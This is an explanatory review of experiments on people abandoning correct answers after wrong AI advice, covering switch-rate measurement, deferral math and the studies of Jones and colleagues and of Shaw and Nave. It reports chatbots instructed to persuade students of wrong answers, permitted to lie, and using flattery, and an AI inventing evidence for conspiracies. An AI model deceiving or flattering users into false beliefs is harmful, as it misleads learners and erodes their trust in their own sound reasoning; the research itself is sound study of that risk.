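# When learners defer to a confident AI over their own correct reasoning

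## What counts as giving up a correct answer, and how it is measured

People who consult an AI system often already have an answer of their own. Sometimes their answer is correct and the AI's is wrong, and some of them switch to the AI's answer. Researchers have run experiments on how often learners do this and what makes it more or less likely. Their methods come mostly from older work on group pressure, cockpit automation and advice between people.

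Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, asked undergraduates about a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10. The students had to say whether the jar was half full on day 5 or day 9. Suppose a student works back by one doubling and correctly picks day 9. In one version of the experiment, the student then sees a single message, labeled as coming from an AI assistant, that says 'The correct answer is: "Day 5"' and gives no argument. The student has to answer again, and can keep day 9 or change to day 5.

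A classmate who chose day 5 from the start would see the same message, stay on day 5 and hand in the same wrong answer. Both students end up agreeing with a mistaken AI, but only the one who began with day 9 gave up a correct answer. This research is hard to interpret largely because some figures combine the two cases. The initial answer is the one a person gives before seeing the AI's. A harmful switch is a change from a correct initial answer to a wrong one after AI advice, and its rate is the share of correct initial answers that people give up when the AI disagrees. A helpful switch is a change from a wrong initial answer to a correct one.

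Three kinds of research are relevant to cases like this. Conformity experiments study how people move their answers towards those of others. In the best known, Solomon Asch tested whether people would misjudge a line's length to match a group. Automation-bias studies examine people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation instead of checking for themselves, or despite contrary evidence. Advice-taking studies measure how far people revise a judgement after learning an adviser's.

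*More Isn't Always Better* (Tsuchiya and Baba, 2026) describes two motives for conformity. People may conform because they assume others are more likely to be right (informational) or because they want to avoid the social consequences of standing out (normative). A student alone with a chatbot has nobody to stand out from, so the motive there is probably informational.

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, in *Automation Bias*, studied pilots of "glass cockpits", in which computer displays replace most of the dials, and defined the bias by the two kinds of error it produces. In an error of omission, the pilot misses a problem because the automation did not flag it. In an error of commission, the pilot follows an automated recommendation that the other instruments would have shown to be wrong. Pilots make both errors when they rely on the machine's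 output instead of looking for information themselves. Doctors later took up the term, and Schwartz, Link and colleagues (2023), in *Black Box Warning*, apply it to chatbots, whose authoritative style can make their errors hard to spot. The harmful switch resembles an error of commission, except that the student has already done the checking and reached the correct answer.

### Recording an answer before the advice

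The standard design comes from research on advice-taking, where psychologists call it the Judge-Advisor System. A person (the "judge") answers a question alone, then sees advice and answers again. Jones and colleagues had students answer 30 two-option questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100%. They then gave the students advice on five of those questions and asked for updated answers. Recording both answers lets researchers see which people changed their answers and on which questions.

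Most recent studies of reliance record people's answers before and after they see the AI's advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured whether people rely on AI when they should, and 20 of them took an initial answer first. The initial answer, the advice and the final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible cases.

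| Initial answer | AI's advice | Final answer | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harmful switch |
| Right | Wrong | Right | The person kept a correct answer against the AI |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Helpful switch |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person rejected correct advice |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | The person may have followed the AI, but lost nothing correct |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person found the right answer in spite of the AI |
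| Right | Right | Right | Agreement throughout |
| Right | Right | Wrong | The person left a correct answer that the AI shared |

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's initial answer already matches the AI's advice, the outcome is no evidence of reliance either way. A student who picks day 9, sees an AI recommend day 9 and keeps that answer may have trusted the AI completely or ignored it. People also very rarely abandon an answer that the AI has just endorsed. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2025), online participants predicting which university students would drop out switched away from such an answer in 0.68% of cases. The informative cases are therefore nearly all ones where the person and the AI disagree.

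Researchers in this field agree more on method than on terms. Over-reliance usually means following wrong AI advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct AI advice. By that definition, a student who started with day 5 and kept it has over-relied just as much as one who abandoned day 9. Some researchers use the term more narrowly. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* reserves "over-reliance" for the top row of the table, where someone gives up a correct initial answer. Over-reliance rates from two papers can therefore measure different things. Below, "over-reliance" is used in the wide sense, and "harmful switch" in the narrow one.

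*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) uses two ratios that correspond exactly to the two kinds of switch. "Relative self-reliance" is the share of cases in which the person kept their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong, so it equals one minus the harmful switch rate. "Relative AI reliance" is the share of cases in which the person switched to the AI's answer when they were wrong and the AI was right, which is the helpful switch rate. The paper also uses a "switch fraction", the share of all disagreements in which people switched to the AI's answer, regardless of who was right. A switch fraction of 50% could therefore mean that every switch was helpful or that every switch was harmful.

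Even a properly measured harmful switch rate needs a baseline, because people who are guessing will sometimes guess differently the next time. Jones and colleagues use a baseline of (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the initial answer on a scale from 0 to 1. Under this formula, someone who is certain never switches by chance, and someone with no confidence switches half the time. On questions where students' confidence averaged 21%, the baseline was about 40%, so a raw switching rate of 40% would not be evidence of influence. In their experiment on answers that students held with 95% confidence on average, the baseline was about 3%, so the correction matters very little. The formula is an assumption about how people guess. A control group that answered twice with no advice in between would measure chance switching more directly.

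Asking for an initial answer may change the behaviour under study. Spillner and colleagues cite an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues in which people who answered first agreed with the AI less often than people who saw its recommendation straight away. If committing to an answer makes people hold on to it, harmful switch rates from this design understate the harm to pupils who open the chatbot before thinking. Those pupils never form an answer to give up, though many would have reached a correct one.

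### Why other headline figures mislead

An older and simpler design compares people who have an automated aid with people who do not. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) describes one such experiment, by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick. Eighty student volunteers flew a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Those who relied on the instruments alone responded far more reliably than those with the aid. If the aid is assigned at random, a result like this is good evidence that it lowers average performance, but the comparison cannot show which people would have been right without the aid.

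For example, suppose 100 students answer a multiple-choice question on which the AI is wrong. Sixty of them start with the right answer, and 21 of those switch to the AI's. Of the 40 who start with a wrong answer, 30 end on the AI's, either because they had already picked it or because they switched to it from another wrong answer. The other 10 end on a different wrong answer.

The harmful switch rate is 21 out of 60, or 35%. The adoption rate, meaning the share of all wrong AI suggestions that people give as their final answer, whatever they thought beforehand, is 51 out of 100, or 51%. Accuracy falls from 60% to 39%. All of these figures come from the same classroom session. In 30 of the 51 cases where a student adopted the AI's wrong answer, the student did not have the right answer beforehand, so the adoption rate does not mean that half of the students with a right answer abandoned it.

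How far the adoption rate overstates abandonment depends on how hard the question is. Write s for the share of students who start right, h for the harmful switch rate, and a for the share of initially wrong students who end on the AI's answer. Then

adoption rate = s × h + (1 − s) × a.

In the example, the adoption rate is 0.6 × 0.35 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 0.51. If h and a stay the same, the adoption rate on the same question rises to 67% in a weaker class where only 20 of 100 students start right. It falls to 39% in a stronger class where 90 start right. Students who start right are equally likely to give up their answer in all three classes. The adoption rate exceeds the harmful switch rate whenever a is larger than h, which is usually the case because some students who start wrong already hold the AI's answer.

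The drop in accuracy, by contrast, understates how often students give up correct answers, because the 21 percentage points are averaged over all 100 students, including the 40 who had no correct answer to give up.

Researchers also can't calculate the harmful switch rate from group totals. In an experiment that doesn't collect initial answers, one group of 100 students might work alone and get 60 right, while a comparable group with the AI gets 39 right and gives the AI's wrong answer 51 times. These totals fit the example above, where the rate of loss is 35%. They would also fit if 30 students lost a right answer they would have reached alone, while 9 who would have been wrong got it right, perhaps because a poor explanation from the AI prompted them to think. The rate of loss would then be 50%. *Explain To Decide* (2023) treats whether the AI talked someone into an error or the person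 would have erred anyway as an ethical matter as well as a technical one.

The same caution applies to figures from professional settings. Schwartz and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong diagnosis of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in about a quarter of cases. This figure is an adoption rate, so it includes both clinicians who would have misread the trace unaided and those who would have read it correctly.

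When the AI is right more often than not, average accuracy can hide harmful switches. In the experiment by Spillner and colleagues, the AI was correct on 11 of 15 cases, and participants' accuracy rose from 65.5% on their first choice to 72.3% on their final one. The test statistic they report for this change, over 3,544 pairs of answers, corresponds to roughly 440 answers changed from wrong to right and 200 changed from right to wrong, for a net gain of about seven points.

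### When switching is the reasonable thing to do

A harmful switch can be a reasonable decision despite its bad outcome. Someone who disagrees with a better-informed adviser should often defer, and will occasionally give up a correct answer by doing so.

Take a student who is right on 80% of a certain kind of two-option question and an AI that is right on 90% of them, and suppose that their errors have nothing to do with each other. Over 1,000 questions, the student is right and the AI wrong on 80 (0.8 × 0.1 × 1,000). The student is wrong and the AI right on 180 (0.2 × 0.9 × 1,000). On the other 740 they agree. So among the 260 disagreements the student's own answer is correct 80 times, or 31% of the time. In general, a person who is right with probability p and disagrees with an AI that is right with probability q should believe their own answer with probability

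p(1 − q) / (p(1 − q) + q(1 − p)).

With q still at 0.9, a student who is right 95% of the time should believe their own answer with probability 0.68, and should keep it. On these assumptions, students should keep their answer if they are right more often than the AI (p > q) and switch if they are right less often (p < q).

Suppose the 80% student follows this advice and switches at every disagreement. Accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, and the helpful and harmful switch rates are both 100%. Judged by the harmful switch rate alone, this student is as credulous as possible, but no other policy based only on p and q would earn a better mark. If the 95% student did the same, accuracy would drop to 90%. A harmful switch rate therefore means little without the helpful switch rate and the frequency of each kind of disagreement. Researchers have measured over-reliance more often than under-reliance.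 In the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 of the 22 studies measured over-reliance and 8 measured under-reliance.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, build a more general standard on the same idea. They compare people's results with the best result anyone could get by combining the information in the person's own prediction and the AI's. This comparison also requires the person's prediction from before they saw the advice.

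The formula rests on several assumptions, some of which matter more than others.

This calculation assumes two options, so if the person and the AI disagree, one of them must be right. With four options, both can be wrong. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, the 80% student's confidence in the initial answer falls from 0.31 to 0.29, which doesn't change the choice between the two answers.

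The calculation assumes that the student's errors and the AI's are independent. Tsuchiya and Baba note that much of the value of extra advice comes from this independence, because unrelated errors tend to cancel out. If a badly worded question misleads both the student and the AI, they disagree less often and the exact probabilities change, but with two options the dividing line is still p = q.

The assumption that fails most easily is that each side's track record is the only evidence about which answer is right. The sourdough problem is a counterexample. A jar that is full on day 10 and doubles daily was half full on day 9, and a student who has followed that step can check it again in a few seconds. After checking, the student is far more likely to be right on this question than on an average puzzle. At p = 0.99 and q = 0.9, the formula gives 0.92, so the student should stay with day 9.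 An argument from the AI can also change the probabilities, in either direction, if the student can assess it.

This leads to the practical trouble with the formula: p and q have to be the probabilities for the question at hand, and learners seldom know either. Their sense of p can be badly off. Of the answers that participants in the experiments of Jones and colleagues gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong. Someone who feels 95% sure, and puts that into the formula against an AI that is right 90% of the time, gets 0.68 and stays. If answers held that firmly are right only 55% of the time, the correct figure is 0.12. (Jones and colleagues chose questions that people tend to get wrong, so confidence is probably a better guide on ordinary coursework.)

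The AI's accuracy is harder still to judge. A student may have read that a chatbot scores 90% on some examination, but that is an average. The same chatbot could be right on nearly every routine exercise and wrong on most questions with a catch, and nothing on the question shows the student which kind it is. In many of the experiments, researchers deliberately make the AI wrong on every question that counts. Participants cannot know this, and they bring expectations from the chatbots they use at home, so a harmful switch in the laboratory may be a sensible response to those expectations.

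People may not learn from experience when to doubt a chatbot. Jones and colleagues point out that people mostly consult chatbots about things they don't already know, so they are badly placed to notice errors and may learn the right answer late or never. Calibration, the match between how far people trust an adviser and how often the adviser is right, seems to depend heavily on ground-truth feedback, which means being told the correct answer after each question. In one of their experiments, students discussed five questions with an AI and received no such feedback. The AI persuaded students on the fifth question 89% of the time when it had argued for the wrong answer on all of the first four, and 90% of the time when it had been right on all four.

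## Undergraduates argued out of the answers they were surest of

The students in that experiment began with an average confidence of 23% in their own answer to the fifth question, so almost any adviser might have moved them. Experiment 3, one of four that Jones and colleagues ran, was a much harder test for the AI because it had to argue against the correct answer that each student felt surest of. After a conversation with it, 42% of the students gave up that answer.

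### How the experiments worked

All four experiments start with the same 30 two-option questions: 15 on physics, 6 on probability, 5 on general facts and 4 on logic. The researchers chose questions that people often get wrong and have plenty to say about. One asks whether there are more possible legal arrangements of a chessboard or more atoms in the universe. The answer is atoms, by a huge margin, but the chessboard is easy to argue for because the number of possible chess *games* does exceed the number of atoms. In a trial run, 90 undergraduates got 47% of the questions right, slightly worse than chance, with an average confidence of 64%.

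The researchers then use each participant's answers to choose five questions for advice. The first four, which give the adviser a track record, are two that the participant got right with high confidence and two that they got wrong with high confidence. An adviser with a helpful record argues for the correct answer on all four, one with a mixed record on two, and one with an unhelpful record on none.

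A helpful adviser therefore agrees with the student on the two questions they got right and disagrees on the two they got wrong, while an unhelpful adviser does the reverse. Both agree twice and disagree twice, so the student can't tell whether an adviser is helpful by counting how often it agrees. On the fifth question, which is the test, the adviser always argues against the student's answer.

For each of the five questions, the student writes the first message in a chat that can last up to five minutes. In Experiment 1, the average conversation lasted 1.2 minutes and had about six messages. After the chat, the student answers the question again. In some versions, the student then gets ground-truth feedback before moving on to the next question.

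The adviser in the first three experiments was GPT-4.5, which OpenAI has since withdrawn. The researchers instructed it to persuade the student of an assigned answer, right or wrong, and never to change sides. They also told it to build rapport and that it was "authorised to lie directly to the user". The students knew from the consent form that the study involved some deception, but not what kind. In the students' instructions, the researchers called the AI "an advisor", warned that it might not always be correct and asked them to think critically.

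### Losing the answer they were surest of

Experiment 3 had 420 psychology undergraduates from one American university. Each student's fifth question was the one they had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The researchers randomly assigned students to an AI with a helpful or unhelpful record, to feedback or no feedback, and to a conversation or a hint. The hint was the one-line message quoted earlier, and students could not reply to it.

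On the fifth question, every student started with the right answer and the AI always argued for the wrong one, so the share who switched is the harmful switch rate. It was 42% after a conversation and 17% after a hint. The rate varied widely across the eight groups, which had 39 to 61 students each.

| Feedback after each question | AI's record on the first four questions | Harmful switches after a conversation | Harmful switches after a hint |
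|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | All right | 67% | 25% |
| Yes | All wrong | 21% | 6% |
| No | All right | 38% | 19% |
| No | All wrong | 48% | 16% |

Some of these students might have changed their answer without any persuasion, but at such high confidence, the (1 − c)/2 baseline predicts switching by chance only about 3% of the time.

People who overrate their own certainty may change their minds more often than this formula allows. As a rough check, the table shows that 6% of students who had seen the AI get four out of four questions wrong, or about three students, switched answers after a hint. These students had good reason to ignore the hint, so spontaneous switching on these questions is probably not much more common than that. Subtracting 6 percentage points instead of 3 would still mean that the AI caused more than a third of students in the conversation groups to abandon a correct answer.

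With feedback, the AI's record made a very large difference. The students behind the 67% in the top row had good grounds for switching, even though that figure looks like the worst result in the table. They had just learned that two of the four answers they felt sure of were wrong, and that the AI had been right both times it disagreed with them. On that evidence, deferring was the better choice on the fifth question too, but it failed because the researchers had arranged for the AI to be wrong.

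In the second row, 21% of students let the AI talk them out of an answer they were almost certain of. This is harder to excuse, because they had already seen the AI argue for four wrong answers in a row, and their own answer had proved correct both times they disagreed with it. The difference from the baseline just missed the usual .05 cut-off for statistical significance (p = .067), but with only about 50 students in the group, that is weak evidence that the AI had no effect.

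Without feedback, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. Chance could easily produce the gap between 38% and 48%, and the gap is in the opposite direction from what we would expect if students noticed a bad adviser.

The hint groups show the same pattern at a lower level. Jones and colleagues had expected the record to matter more in conversation, where an adviser can build a relationship, but they found no such difference in switching rates. Students' confidence did respond somewhat more to the record in conversation, though that result was barely significant. The researchers think students learn how reliable an AI's answers are much as they would for any other clue, and that conversation adds a separate persuasive effect.

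### When students were less sure

Experiments 1 and 2 used the same first stages but ended on a question the student was unsure about. The 123 students in Experiment 1, who received feedback, averaged 21% confidence on that question, and the 128 in Experiment 2, who received none, averaged 23%. Students had the right answer to the last question about half the time, so the overall persuasion rates include both harmful and helpful switches.

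With feedback, the AI persuaded 95% of students if its record was helpful, 80% if it was mixed and 61% if it was unhelpful. Without feedback, it persuaded 90%, 88% and 89%, respectively. Even the lowest rate, 61%, was clearly above the chance baseline of about 40%.

In Experiment 1, students gave up 82% of their correct initial answers and corrected 76% of their wrong ones. Their accuracy on the last question fell from 51% to 47%, so talking with a fluent and apparently knowledgeable adviser left them no better informed.

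I would not rank the 82% harmful switch rate as worse than the 42% in Experiment 3, because a student who is 21% confident has often just guessed right and loses only a mark by switching. The students in Experiment 3 gave up answers they had good reason to think they knew.

### Is trust earned or only lost?

The researchers concluded that people start out trusting the AI and lose that trust when they see it fail. They had predicted that students would start out wary and defer more as the AI proved reliable.

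The evidence that trust in the AI starts high is strong. In Experiment 4, the AI persuaded 83% of the people who disagreed with it on the first question, before it had any track record. The evidence that visible failures reduce trust is also good. In Experiment 1, an AI that was always wrong persuaded 56% of the students who disagreed with it on the first question and 35% on the fourth. For an AI that was right half the time, the rate fell from 77% to 54%.

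Trust may sometimes be earned. In Experiment 3, an AI that had been right four times persuaded 67% of students who received feedback and 38% of those who did not. The AI had the same instructions in both groups, and the students differed only in whether they learned that it had been right. With about 50 students in each group, the gap is roughly three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. Feedback also taught these students that some of their own confident answers were wrong, and the resulting self-doubt may have contributed to the gap. But students whose AI had an unhelpful record learned the same thing about themselves, and they switched much less.

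In Experiment 4, Jones and colleagues tested whether a confirmed record of success makes an AI more persuasive by comparing the first question with the last. When the AI had been right throughout, persuasion rose from 83% to 90%, which was not significant. They acknowledge that this comparison was uneven, because the AI argued for the truth more often on the first question than on the last. A fairer comparison showed a rise from 74% to 90%, which was just significant, though another version of the analysis found no significant rise. A confirmed record of success probably adds some trust, but most people defer from the start, which leaves little room for an increase.

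On the first four questions of Experiment 3, in conversations without feedback, the AI changed the minds of 81% of students when it argued for the right answer and 48% when it argued for the wrong one. Students with an unhelpful AI therefore kept their own answer about half the time they disagreed with it, yet they were no more sceptical on the last question. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were sure enough to keep their own answer but not sure enough to conclude that the adviser was unreliable. They may need an outside authority to confirm the error before they draw that conclusion.

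Students' ratings of the AI reflected its accuracy somewhat better than their behaviour did. In Experiment 2, they reported that the always-wrong AI made mistakes more often than the always-right one (4.0 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale), but they followed both equally. In Experiment 1, they rated the always-wrong AI at 2.5 out of 7 for reliability, yet 61% of them then ended up with its answer. They also couldn't tell why it was wrong, and thought it about as likely that the AI had made honest errors as that someone had instructed it to mislead them.

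### AI advisers and human ones

For Experiment 4, the researchers recruited American adults instead of students, using Prolific, a website that finds paid participants for research. The participants' average age was 37. The researchers kept data from 386 people, of whom 263 received advice and most of the others acted as human advisers. GPT-5 replaced the earlier AI. Everyone who received advice also received feedback, and their adviser had been right on either all or half of the first four questions.

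The human advisers had the same instructions to persuade, and about half the time they had to argue against their own initial answer. The people being advised did not know whether their adviser was a person or an AI, but 94% of those who had the AI identified it correctly afterwards.

Across all five questions, participants ended up on the AI's answer 83% of the time and on the human adviser's 65% of the time. These figures don't measure how often people switched, because they include questions on which the adviser agreed with the participant from the start. The last question gives a cleaner comparison because the adviser always disagreed. Participants' average confidence on that question was 90%. When the AI argued for the wrong answer, 63% of people who had been right switched to it, compared with 33% for human advisers. The AI also led to more helpful switches, from a wrong answer to the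 right one (78% against 65%).

A good record helped the AI much more than it helped the human advisers. The AI persuaded 90% of people on the last question after being right on all of the first four, and 55% after being right on half. The human advisers persuaded 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be chance.

One likely reason is that the human advisers often couldn't explain the answers they had to defend. Even when they argued for the correct option, 35% of their conversations contained a false statement, compared with about 5% of the AI's. One told a participant that "Mount Everest isn't even a mile tall". Such errors may have made their correct answers less credible. They did worst when they had chosen the right answer themselves but had to argue for a wrong one, persuading only 26% of people. A teacher or a strong classmate would be tougher competition for the AI than these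 advisers, who were strangers with no special knowledge of the subject and typed messages a quarter as long as the AI's.

### How far confidence protects a correct answer

In every experiment, people were harder to persuade when they were more confident. Jones and colleagues estimated the size of this effect by pooling all the questions on which the AI's record was no guide to whether it was telling the truth.

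| Initial answer | Predicted switching at 50% confidence | Predicted switching at 90% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Right (a harmful switch) | 82% | 60% |
| Wrong (a helpful switch) | 83% | 77% |

Confidence made people with a correct answer noticeably harder to persuade, but it had a much weaker effect on people with a wrong one. When people were 50% confident, the AI was about equally persuasive whether it argued for the truth or against it. When they were 90% confident, it was 17 points more persuasive when arguing for the truth. A plausible explanation is that people who are confident and right often know something they can check the AI's argument against, while people who are confident and wrong are more likely to run into an argument they can't answer. Still, 60% of people who were 90% sure of a correct answer gave it up in a chat lasting a minute or two, which most people would not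 expect to do.

The advantage for true claims also depended on students having an argument to examine, because a bare answer gives them no reasoning to find fault with. In the groups without feedback in Experiment 3, hints that gave only an answer on the first four questions moved 25% of students when the hint was right and 32% when it was wrong.

Some of the advantage may have come from the AI giving up. Despite its instructions, it conceded in 8% of the conversations where it had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of the 1,467 where it had to defend a right one. The sourdough question was by far the hardest for it, and GPT-4.5 conceded 54% of the time when it had to argue that the jar was half full on day 5. This was the final question for 47 of the 420 students in Experiment 3, so the 42% switching rate includes some conversations in which the AI conceded.

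Excluding the conversations in which the AI conceded reduced the overall advantage for true claims to just below significance, although it strengthened the advantage's link with confidence. Jones and colleagues treat the reduced advantage as a lower bound, because an AI is most likely to concede to a student who understands the problem and presses the point, so the exclusion removes some of the students whom the truth helped most.

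### Flattery and the enjoyment of thinking

The researchers also looked for features of the conversations that were linked to successful persuasion. They used an AI model to label 3,563 conversations for 14 features, after checking its labels against those of two human coders on a smaller sample. Flattery had the most consistent link with persuasion. When the AI complimented the participant in its first message, its odds of persuading them were about 2.5 times as high, even after adjusting for the length and tone of what the participant had written. For example, if a participant's chance of being persuaded was 60% without a compliment, it would be about 79% with one.

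The flattery was not assigned at random, so it may not have caused the difference. The AI could have been complimenting people who already sounded receptive. Flattery also can't be essential, because GPT-5 used it in only 8% of its conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5 on the same set of questions, and still persuaded most of the people it disagreed with.

Students in the first three experiments filled in a 30-item questionnaire on susceptibility to persuasion. Of the ten traits it measured, need for cognition (how much a person enjoys effortful thinking) was the most clearly related to the results. Students one standard deviation above average on this trait were about 4 percentage points less likely to be persuaded, a small effect compared with the 25-point gap between conversations and hints. After the researchers corrected for testing ten traits, the effect was borderline for switching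 answers and clear only for changes in confidence.

Undergraduates who rated their expertise in physics, logic or probability higher gave more correct initial answers but were no more resistant to the AI. But only 3% of the ratings were "advanced", so the experiments can't show how real experts would fare.

### Would an ordinary mistaken chatbot do as well?

Jones and colleagues told their chatbot to persuade students and not to back down, and they allowed it to lie. None of these conditions applies when a chatbot simply gets a homework question wrong. Each could have inflated the rates they found, and other experiments give some idea of how much.

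Of the things that make an AI persuasive, the instruction to persuade may matter least. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) had an AI argue against conspiracy theories that American adults believed. An AI told to change people's minds lowered their belief by 10.9 points on a 100-point scale, and one told only to inform them lowered it by 11.6. Telling the AI to persuade without facts or reasoning cut the effect to 3.8 points. A single message tailored to the person, with no chance to reply, kept about 79% of the effect of a full dialogue.

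If the same holds for students and wrong answers, conversations beat hints in Experiment 3 mainly because they gave reasons. A chatbot that gave a wrong answer with a worked explanation would then do much of the same damage in one message. The parallel is loose because the AI in *Just the Facts* argued for true claims. The comparison between informing and persuading was also too small to reliably detect a difference of less than about half the effect.

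In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked an AI to argue for conspiracy theories that people were unsure about. The AI raised belief by 11.9 points when it was free to invent evidence, and by about 4.6 points when it was told to make only accurate claims. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI stopped arguing for the theory, so permission to lie may matter less than it first appears.

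A mistaken chatbot also presents false claims as true, without anyone asking it to. Any explanation of why the jar is half full on day 5 must contain a false step, whether the AI invented it on purpose or made a mistake. The main difference may be how convincing the false step is. An AI that is free to invent can choose whatever sounds best, but GPT-4.5 was often defending answers it would have rejected if asked neutrally, which is probably why it sometimes lost track of its argument. A model that has made a natural mistake may argue for it more coherently.

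The order never to change sides probably did raise the rates. When the AI conceded, its success where it had disagreed with the participant fell from 71% to 8%, and an ordinary chatbot might back down more readily when a student objects. The student has to object first, though. Only about three in ten participants openly disagreed with the adviser during the conversation. (That count includes conversations in which the two agreed from the start, so the share among those with something to object to is likely higher.)

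The hint groups are the closer comparison for a chatbot that only states a wrong answer. Without feedback, which is how most people use chatbots, 16% to 19% of students in these groups gave up a correct answer they were almost certain of. But the researchers introduced the hint as coming from "an experimental AI assistant", and the adviser in the chat as just "an advisor". The word "experimental" may have made some students wary. If so, a familiar chatbot would sway more students than the hint did, and the label would account for part of the gap between hints and conversations.

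A paid quiz gives a more cautious estimate for conversations. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid people for correct answers to ten two-option questions and told them that their chat partner's input "may or may not be helpful". On each question, the partner argued for the right or the wrong answer at random. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model, argued for the wrong answer, people chose it 46% of the time. Because people gave no answer before the chat, this figure measures how often they adopted the wrong answer, not how often they abandoned a right one. A control group working alone got 70% right, against 55% for people whom Claude was trying to mislead. Claude must therefore have led them to miss at least a fifth of the questions they would otherwise have got right, and more if some of its poor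 arguments steered other people to the correct option.

People also did some learning during the quiz, even without feedback. Their acceptance of Claude's wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question, while their acceptance of its right answers barely changed. This seems to conflict with the flat results of Jones and colleagues. Ten questions gave people more chances to notice the AI's mistakes than four did, and the rewards may have made them look harder. They may also have tired of Claude's style, which was more repetitive than the human persuaders', though that alone wouldn't explain why they grew warier only of its wrong answers.

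Wrong advice can do harm even when no one argues for it. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people’s willingness to say “I don’t know”*, gave 3,132 people difficult questions that they could decline to answer, and made the AI's advice wrong. People with access to the AI were right about a third as often as people without it, and nearly twice as confident. They were also less willing to decline, and this effect was similar whether they had asked for the advice or it appeared on the screen unrequested. Because the study compared groups, it can't show how many people would have given up a correct answer of their own.

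The tricky questions that Jones and colleagues chose may be the biggest obstacle to applying their rates to schoolwork. Anyone who noticed the trickiness had reason to believe an adviser who said the obvious answer was a trap. On ordinary coursework, a student who feels 95% sure is more often right and has less reason to give way. The students in these experiments also had little to lose, since they earned nothing for a correct answer.

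## Adults free to consult a chatbot that is often wrong

Jones and colleagues gave students advice whether or not they wanted it. Outside the laboratory, people decide when to ask a chatbot, and someone who already knows the answer may not ask. Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, left that choice to the participants. Across their three studies, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at reasoning puzzles, usually with an optional chatbot on the screen. They opened it on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When it gave them a wrong answer, they usually submitted it.

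### Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer

The puzzles came from the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought. In its best-known question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. How much is the ball? Many people immediately think of 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is 5 cents, which makes the bat $1.05 and the total $1.10. Shaw and Nave used seven questions of this type, reworded so that fewer people would recognise them.

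The chatbot was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and it would discuss any topic. When a participant asked about the puzzle on the screen, hidden instructions made it give either the right answer or the tempting wrong one, at random, with a short explanation. For the bat and ball puzzle, the wrong answer would have been 10 cents. Shaw pointed out in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026) that participants needed only a little checking to find out which kind of answer they had.

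In the first study, 359 people came to a university laboratory, where 121 worked alone and 238 could consult the chatbot. Those who opened the chat followed its advice 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% when it was wrong. People working alone solved 45.8% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71.0% when its answer was right and 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Both of these figures include puzzles on which they never opened the chat.

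The chatbot also made people more confident. Those who could consult it reported average confidence of 77%, compared with 65% for people working alone, although they solved only about five percentage points more of the puzzles. People who happened to get more wrong answers from the chatbot were not noticeably less confident.

### How many right answers the advice cost

Participants did not record an answer before opening the chat, so the 79.8% is an adoption rate among participants who consulted the chatbot, not a harmful switch rate. It includes anyone who had already thought of the tempting answer on their own.

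Shaw and Nave assigned people to the two groups at random, so their figures still allow a rough estimate of the loss. Access to a chatbot with the wrong answer lowered accuracy by 14.3 points (from 45.8% to 31.5%), but people opened the chat on only 52.8% of those puzzles. If an unopened chat does no harm, the whole loss comes from the puzzles where people opened it, which works out to 14.3 ÷ 0.528, or about 27 fewer right answers for every 100 times someone read the wrong advice.

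In those same 100 cases, about 80 people followed the advice, so at most 20 still got the puzzle right. Another 27 would have got it right without the advice, so people lost at least 57% of the right answers they would otherwise have given. The other 53 who followed the AI would probably have got the puzzle wrong anyway, so only about a third of those who followed wrong advice lost a right answer by doing so.

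The assumption about unopened chats looks sound, because in the second study people who used the chatbot at most once did about as well as people without it. Sampling error is a bigger worry, since it could move the figure of 27 by eight or nine in either direction.

Many of the people who seemed to lose a right answer had probably never formed one, because they opened the chat first. Shaw defended leaving that choice to the participants in an interview with Dolan (2026), *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to “cognitive surrender,” study finds*. He argued that showing people a ready-made AI answer differs from letting them decide whether and how to consult a live assistant.

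### Thirty seconds per puzzle

Shaw and Nave expected people in a hurry to rely on the AI more. In the second study, they gave 228 of the 485 participants a 30-second countdown on each puzzle. Everyone had access to the chatbot on all but one randomly placed puzzle, which served as the baseline. On that puzzle, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

The time limit did not obviously make people more dependent on the chatbot. They opened it slightly less often with the limit than without it (49.9% of the time against 53.9%), followed its wrong advice about as often (72.3% against 74.6%), and followed its right advice less often (67.4% against 80.3%). Typing a question and reading the reply takes time, and Shaw and Nave counted a puzzle as wrong if the clock ran out, so some people may have accepted the right answer too late to enter it.

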